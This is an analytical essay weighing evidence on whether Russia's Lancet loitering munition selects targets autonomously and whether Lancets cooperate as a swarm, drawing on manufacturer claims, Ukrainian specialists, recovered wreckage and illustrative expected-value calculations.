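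In the familiar attack sequence the case study describes, the ground control station selects the target from the reconnaissance drone's video, then sends the Lancet coordinates and selected images before launch or before the final approach. The images would let the drone compare what its camera sees with the intended target, which matters when the coordinates are slightly off or the vehicle has moved. Bondar calls this a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which the munition mainly carries out decisions made by operators and ground equipment. Elsewhere the case study describes a move towards "supervised autonomy", in which software plays the decisive part once an attack has begun. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different stages of a strike.

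In June 2025 ZALA announced that a Lancet system had disabled a Magura V7, a Ukrainian uncrewed boat armed with two Sidewinder anti-aircraft missiles. A fast boat on open water would be a good test of automatic guidance, since it can turn sharply but has little clutter around it. Bondar's informants, Ukrainian technical specialists who had studied the footage, told CSIS that the drone's manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's and were hard to reconcile with an onboard algorithm making the decisions. Judging from a flight path whether a human is in control is subjective, and these specialists were on the side that lost the boat. But ZALA's announcement, as quoted in TASS's *Russia uses Lancet loitering munition in protecting Crimea, destroying unmanned boats*, does not mention autonomy.

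### One name on several aircraft

ZALA now openly uses the name IRRA for its military drones, but the software does different jobs on different aircraft. ZALA's *Intelligence reconnaissance*, an account of operations near Kherson, describes IRRA on the Z-16, where it picks out guns, groups of vehicles and camouflaged positions and passes the data to strike units. A May 2026 www1.ru article, *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment, including the Swedish-British BvS 10 "Viking"*, cites ZALA and describes IRRA on the Lancet. It contains the strongest recent version of the claim, that the munition "independently finds, identifies, and attacks the target" without the operator in the final segment of flight.

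| Occasion | Where the software is | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEX 2025, Abu Dhabi | the munitions | searches for and identifies priority targets | Novichkov |
| Dubai Airshow 2025 | Z-16E reconnaissance drone | detects, identifies and tracks targets | ZALA |
| DSA 2026, Kuala Lumpur | Z-16E reconnaissance drone | detects and tracks targets | Mandal |
| Operations near Kherson | Z-16 reconnaissance drone | picks out priority targets and alerts strike units | ZALA |
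| Strikes shown in May 2026 | the Lancet | finds, identifies and attacks in the final segment | www1.ru |

The export versions may lack features that Russia keeps for itself, so the accounts from Dubai and Kuala Lumpur do not rule out recognition software on Russian Lancets. But they show that "a Lancet system with AI" often means a reconnaissance drone that helps people find things. A representative of the Russian arms exporter told Mandal that the munitions' new feature was thermal imaging.

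The targets in www1.ru's list of strikes include three armoured fighting vehicles, a tank, two radar stations, a Viking tracked carrier, three pickup trucks and a minivan. A recognition program can be trained to identify the outline of a tank or a radar, but a minivan in military service may look exactly like a family's. Either a person judged from context that this one was a target, or the software treated an ordinary van as a target. The first explanation seems more likely, particularly since Z-16 drones were there to film the results.

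### Finishing an attack and choosing a target

ZALA's more modest claim of June 2026, that a Lancet can complete its attack after losing the link to its operator, is entirely plausible, and the ability would be useful. If the link breaks 1 km from the target, a Lancet diving at 300 km/h still has 12 seconds to fly. A truck moving at 40 km/h covers about 130 m in that time, so a drone that flew to the truck's last known position would miss. A drone with a working lock could follow the truck, and a jammer beside the road would then act too late to stop the attack.

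The Molniya, a far cheaper Russian drone, already does this. It began as a garage project of foam and plywood, and its first version reportedly cost about $300. According to Bondar, all the mass-produced variants have a basic target lock, which follows an object by contrast and movement and keeps working if the signal fails. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Since such a cheap drone has this function, there is little reason to doubt that ZALA can provide it on the Lancet, which costs tens of thousands of dollars.

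But by then a person has already chosen the target and started the attack. Russia's Defence Ministry describes the weapon similarly. In ZALA's *Russian Defense Ministry*, crews strike "confirmed targets", while a "semiautomatic guidance system" corrects the flight path for the weather and the target's movement.

The boundary is less clear when a drone loses sight of its target. Suppose smoke covers a truck for a few seconds and three similar trucks are visible when it clears. If the Lancet dives on whichever one best matches its stored image, the drone has made the choice instead of the crew. The claim relayed by www1.ru, that a munition finds and identifies its target in the final segment, could describe this kind of recovery. How much the drone's choice matters depends on how far it may search. Searching within 50 m of a position the crew has marked is a correction, but Zakharov described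 autonomous target selection in 2023, with the drone searching several kilometres of countryside for anything resembling a howitzer.

TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* says that a Lancet whose debris fell in central Kyiv reportedly carried artificial intelligence. It cites the military analyst Oleksii Hetman, who explained that Lancets with visual recognition need no outside control signal. TSN adds that such drones search using stored images. If the images show a particular building, a person chose the target before launch, as in a cruise missile strike, but if they show types of vehicle, the drone chooses its target when it arrives. Hetman was explaining how such drones work in general, so his explanation does not establish which kind of image this one had.

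CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* applies a much stricter standard and concludes that nobody has fielded a system that plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds its target and chooses how to strike. A Lancet could fail to meet that standard and still select its own targets, since a person could plan the route and leave only the final choice of target to the drone.

Physical evidence could settle the matter more firmly than definitions or video. Ukrainian forces recovered V2Us in late 2025 that had no modem or other external communication system, so nobody could have approved their targets in flight. The Lancets that Faragasso studied did contain communications equipment, so the case that Lancets select their own targets still depends mainly on their maker's claims. The equipment does not prove that a person chose every target, since a crew can leave a radio unused.

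## Whether Lancets cooperate in flight

Suppose four munitions arrive over an area and find a radar worth 10, a howitzer worth 4 and a tank worth 3. These values are invented, and so is the assumption that each dive has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If every munition follows the rule Zakharov described on television and attacks the most valuable target it can see, all four dive on the radar. The radar survives only if all four fail, which happens one time in sixteen, so the expected value destroyed is 10 × 15/16 = 9.375. If two attack the radar, one the howitzer and one the tank, the expected value destroyed is 10 × 3/4 + 4 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = 11, about 17% more.

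A crew could get the same 11 without any communication between munitions. If a reconnaissance drone has already found the three vehicles, the crew can assign the targets before launch. It can do better by sending the munitions one at a time, watching each result from above and aiming the next at the most valuable target left. The first success is then worth 10, the second 4 and the third 3, for an expected total of about 13.1. This takes longer, though, so the howitzer and the tank may drive away. Russian crews already do roughly this when they send one Lancet after another.

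Three burning vehicles after a simultaneous attack would therefore not prove that the munitions had divided the targets among themselves. Their response to a loss would be better evidence. For example, Ukrainian gunners might shoot down one of the two munitions heading for the radar. The expected value is then 8.5 if the other three carry on with one target each, but 9.5 if the one assigned to the tank switches to the radar. A cooperating munition would therefore turn away from a tank in plain view to join the attack on the radar, while a munition in an uncoordinated salvo would hit the tank.

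An operator watching several video feeds could order the same turn, so even this footage would need support from wreckage. The strongest evidence there would be software that exchanges target assignments with other munitions, along with a radio or camera system to carry or observe the signals. A radio alone would be ambiguous, because drones also use radios to relay a crew's commands.

### The search for Izdeliye 53

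Evidence of cooperation would most likely come from the new container-launched model, but nobody has publicly documented a launch, wreck or strike that certainly involved one. Telegram channels credited it with a strike on an RM-70, but an ordinary Lancet probably carried out that attack. In 2023 a Ukrainian rocket hit an unusual Lancet launcher in the Tokmak area of southern Ukraine, which was a catapult on a civilian trailer towed by an SUV. Army Recognition's *Ukrainian HIMARS destroys unconventional Russian Lancet launcher* described a multiple launcher for the newest Lancets as something Russia might still be developing.

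Izdeliye 53 was also missing from the Lancet-E family that ZALA showed in Kuala Lumpur in April 2026. Mandal lists upgraded versions of Izdeliye 51E and 52E and the Z-16E reconnaissance drone. He identifies a container-launched munition at the same show as Kalashnikov's Rus-PE, a portable system with a warhead of up to 2 kg. Russia may be keeping Izdeliye 53 for its own forces, but its exporter was willing to sell a container-launched munition, and a launcher that saves crews time would be easy to advertise.

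Rogatkin said that ZALA had worked out the swarm method on earlier Lancets, so the missing aircraft does not settle whether Lancets cooperate in flight. To cooperate, those earlier drones would need to communicate with or observe each other. The link that Mironov's operator described in August 2026 connects a Lancet to a reconnaissance drone, and no public source documents a link between two Lancets.

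In February 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who was then advising the defence minister, reported that Russia was fitting Chinese mesh modems to its drones. In a mesh network each radio can pass on traffic for the others. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems Into V2U Strike Drones* names the V2U, the Gerbera decoy, the Shahed, the Molniya and the Kub, but not the Lancet. ZALA makes both the Kub and the Lancet, so the Lancet could plausibly carry such a modem too. Finding one would show that Lancets could form a network, but they might use it only to communicate with their crews.

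### The Lancets sent towards Kyiv

On 16 March 2026, debris from a drone with X-shaped wings fell near the Independence Monument in central Kyiv. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military news outlet, identified it as a Lancet and gave the most specific argument so far for a Lancet swarm. The drone had arrived in a group attack, and its wreck had coloured circles like those on V2U drones, which analysts believe help V2Us stay together. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Defense Express thought it highly probable that the drone used artificial intelligence for swarming, and did not rule out mesh modems or mobile networks.

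Four days later, Markic (2026) wrote about the modems with more certainty in *Ukraine, the case of the LANCET loitering munition over Kyiv*, saying that their use "appears to be confirmed" without citing a recovered modem. Khomenko, in *Russian Lancet Drones Reaching Kyiv Equipped With Western Technology, Ukraine Says*, reports that Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's adviser on sanctions, had meanwhile described the electronics, listing a lidar (a laser rangefinder that can map surroundings), camera modules, extra memory and a processor. These parts would suit a drone that navigates by itself equally well whether it flew alone or in a swarm.

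Beskrestnov at first denied that a Lancet could have reached Kyiv and suggested that a Shahed had dropped the debris. The next day he gave a different account, which The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia used 40 Lancets in Kyiv propaganda effort* sets out most fully. He said that Russian forces had waited for a favourable wind, replaced the warheads of about 40 Lancets with extra batteries and launched them towards the capital. He said they had also sent Shaheds carrying Lancet fragments in case none of the Lancets got through, though a few did. Beskrestnov thought the purpose was to give the manufacturer a story that would justify new purchases.

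An upgraded Lancet could reach the city from Belarus, about 90 km away. With 50 minutes' endurance and a cruising speed of 110 km/h, it would cover about 92 km even without the extra battery. From Russia, more than 200 km away, the flight would take about two hours. Vlasiuk also said one of the drones had flown to the city under its own power.

The figure of 40 is less certain. Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of independent Russian investigators, doubted in its *Sitrep for March 16-20, 2026* that Russia would use so many on a publicity stunt, because LostArmour counted only slightly more than 100 Lancets a month along the whole front. But LostArmour can count only those it learns of, and Bondar cites a report of roughly 400 launches in September 2025. At that rate, Russia would launch 40 in about three days. The group also doubted that the Russian public would care which type of drone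 had fallen on Kyiv, though it acknowledged that manufacturers and procurement officials might.

Beskrestnov also had a reason to favour his version, since it made an embarrassing breach of Kyiv's defences look like a Russian waste of expensive weapons. He called the mixed group of Lancets and Shaheds a "swarm", but he did not describe them cooperating. If he was right about the warheads, the Lancets had no attack to divide among themselves. The Public's *How the wreckage of the ‘Lancet’ ended up on Maidan* also reports his explanation that at such a distance Lancets could be controlled at an altitude of 1.5 km but could not strike targets on the ground. That describes drones that depend on a radio link to a crew. At most, the drones could have tracked each other to hold formation.

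Ukrainian military intelligence published its findings a week after the attack. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Next-level threat* (2026), it identified the wreck as a Lancet, which it still described as operator-guided. The report mentions no swarm. The agency said it published the parts list to help restrict Russia's access to foreign technology, and Vlasiuk works on sanctions. A Lancet swarm running on American chips would have strengthened the case for both efforts, so its absence from their accounts is stronger evidence against a swarm than it would otherwise be.

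The circles remain unexplained. They could be a visual aid for flying in formation or help Russian troops recognise their own drones. How strongly they suggest that Lancets cooperate in flight depends on their purpose on the V2U.

### The V2U comparison

The evidence for cooperation in flight is much better for the V2U, another Russian attack drone, than for the Lancet. It consists of recovered parts, reported behaviour and interpretation, which Bondar mostly distinguishes from one another.

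| Feature of the V2U | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board | recovered drones | established |
| No modem or other external communication system | drones recovered in October and November 2025 | established for those examples |
| Distinctive coloured marks on the wings | images | established |
| Drones use the marks to recognise one another | fits the marks and the observed flights | inferred |
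| Groups of six or seven, flying at staggered heights | field observations | reported |
| Survivors evade and regroup after a loss | field observations | reported; how they do it is inferred |

The marks could let the drones cooperate without radio. Each drone would use its camera to find its neighbours and adjust its own path, as birds do in a flock, so jammers would have no signal to attack. This would reconcile the 2023 broadcast's promises of immunity to jamming and shared information. It would also be cheap, since paint costs almost nothing and the drone already carries the camera and computer. But Bondar says this reading of the marks cannot be confirmed with certainty.

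In the best-known incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as a decision by the group, but seven drones with identical software and a view of the same scene might all turn and circle without responding to each other. A person could also have been involved, because V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems for mobile networks. The autumn examples had no modem, but that doesn't show that nobody was controlling the drones in May.

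Regrouping is harder to explain without cooperation. A drone that loses sight of its formation while dodging fire can rejoin it only if it has the others' positions or a meeting point. If Lancets have been accurately observed doing this, the simplest explanation is that they observe one another, though a meeting point set before launch could produce similar behavior.

Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* (2026) shows a V2U from February 2026 with a modem working at 1600 to 1800 MHz, so it is no longer safe to assume that every V2U flies without communications. Russian engineers may have added the modem to make the link between the drones more dependable, or to let operators contact them again.

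The V2U shows that Russian engineers can probably make small drones cooperate and that doing so need not be prohibitively expensive, but it does not show that ZALA has done this with the Lancet. The argument based on the circles in Kyiv applies an unconfirmed interpretation of the V2U's markings to another aircraft because the paint is similar.

### What launch numbers can show

Large numbers of Lancets do not imply large groups. The 400 launches reported for September 2025 average about 13 a day along the entire front. There could still have been a few big salvos, but neither the monthly total nor the LostArmour count shows how many Lancets flew together.

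Pavel Gubarev, a pro-Russian militant, said that a group in the Sparta drone unit launched about 100 Lancets in three months from mid-June 2026 and hit only a self-propelled gun, an infantry dugout and a kiosk (Safronov, 2026, *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets*). According to Gubarev, Ukrainian air defences stopped most of the others, and Russian troops shot some down because units had failed to coordinate. He put the total cost at 300 to 500 million roubles, based on a price of 3 to 5.5 million roubles per drone.

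Gubarev was attacking the unit's commanders, whom he accused of wasting drones and reporting successes to their superiors, so he had reason to choose the worst figures. But he had no obvious reason to make Ukraine's air defences look good, and he praised the soldiers who launched the drones. Safronov writes for Militarnyi, a Ukrainian outlet that would welcome the story. Even if the figures are right, one badly led group may not represent the rest of the army.

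About one launch a day is the rate we would expect if crews were sending single munitions, and it would be odd for a weapon whose main advantage came from attacking in numbers. The reported losses to friendly fire are weak evidence about whether Lancets cooperate, because drones can cooperate with each other even when the troops below can't tell whose they are.

The hit rate also affects how useful a swarm would be. If each dive in the opening example succeeded only 3% of the time, sending all four munitions at the radar would destroy an expected value of about 1.15, compared with about 0.80 for the two-one-one division. A well-designed swarm would then send all four at the radar, as uncoordinated munitions would under Zakharov's rule. With these invented values, moving one munition to the howitzer helps only when the hit rate passes about 26%. Cooperation might still help by confusing the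 defenders or timing the approach, but dividing up targets would make little difference until ZALA raised the hit rate.

### Other drones that enter the story

A report that ten Ukrainian drones had selected and attacked people without human oversight circulated in June 2026. It superficially resembles the Lancet claim, but nothing in it involves ZALA. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces it to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who described a test that took place near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications and used onboard software to search for Russian soldiers. Ukraine has not confirmed the test, and as a developer Kokhanovskyy has commercial reasons to talk about it.

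A Russian drone that appeared in October 2026 resembles a Lancet but has a petrol engine, whereas the Lancet is electric. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces use new drone resembling Lancet at front* (2026), Beskrestnov said that information about its name and manufacturer was unconfirmed, and asked for captured examples. He did not describe it as part of a swarm. ZALA may make the drone, but its shape is poor evidence of that, because a different company, the Vostok design bureau, makes the Scalpel, another drone with X-shaped wings that Ukrainian intelligence describes as the Lancet's "younger brother". Until someone identifies the petrol drone, its abilities should not be used as evidence for or against the Lancet's.

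### The argument from absence

Much of the case against a Lancet swarm rests on a lack of observed evidence for one. Bondar argues similarly about Kronshtadt, a Russian company that makes large military drones. In 2021 it promoted a planned combat aircraft called Grom, which would direct up to ten smaller drones that would exchange data, reassign tasks in flight and replace one another after losses. Two years later Kronshtadt announced a partnership with another manufacturer to develop swarm-control software, which Bondar takes as a sign that its own attempts had failed. At a Russian arms exhibition in 2024 it showed a revised airframe for an aircraft still in development.

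Bondar found no public evidence that anyone had fielded the system, and Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm its use. Because Russia readily tries out unfinished weapons in combat, Bondar concludes that the swarm probably never got beyond the concept stage. That conclusion is sound, though the argument is barely needed in Kronshtadt's case, since a swarm directed by the Grom could hardly have been used in combat while the Grom itself was still in development.

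The Lancet is a harder test because Russia launches hundreds of them, and any of those flights could have revealed cooperation. Ukrainian specialists regularly examine the wrecks. If Beskrestnov's account of the Kyiv attack is right, they also received several Lancets without warheads, whose electronics were more likely to survive. Beskrestnov said Ukraine was studying them. The published findings describe computers, cameras and attempts at autonomous guidance, but no system for exchanging targets.

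The case of the V2U drone suggests that observers would notice if Lancets cooperated in flight. Ukrainian sources reported the V2U's group behaviour in 2025, and within months specialists had examined its computer and software and noted that it had no modem. Observers had more reason to look for signs of cooperation in the Lancet, because Lancet swarms had been publicised for three years while Russia had hardly advertised the V2U.

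The inference is weaker because cooperation between Lancets could be hard to detect. A cooperating Lancet might look identical to an ordinary one and differ only in its software, which an explosion would usually destroy. Kronshtadt's swarm, by contrast, needed a large new aircraft that would have been much harder to miss. Video from one nose camera rarely shows what the neighbouring drones are doing. Ukraine may also keep some discoveries secret so that Russia does not learn what Ukrainian specialists have worked out.

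How much the lack of clear public evidence counts against swarm attacks therefore depends on how widely they would have been used. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that regular swarm attacks over three years would have had an 80% chance of leaving such evidence. Finding none would cut the odds that they happened to a fifth of what they were before. If a handful of trials had only a 10% chance of leaving such evidence, finding none would cut their odds by just a tenth. The lack of evidence is a strong reason to doubt routine use, but only a weak reason to doubt small tests like those a Telegram channel reported in October 2023.

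Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) finds that neither side in Ukraine has used true swarms at scale, though some Russian decoys may act as communication relays, a possible step towards cooperation. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* likewise says that swarms have not appeared on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Neither examines the Lancet in detail, so they don't rule out a local experiment, but a Lancet swarm in regular service would be an exception to both findings.
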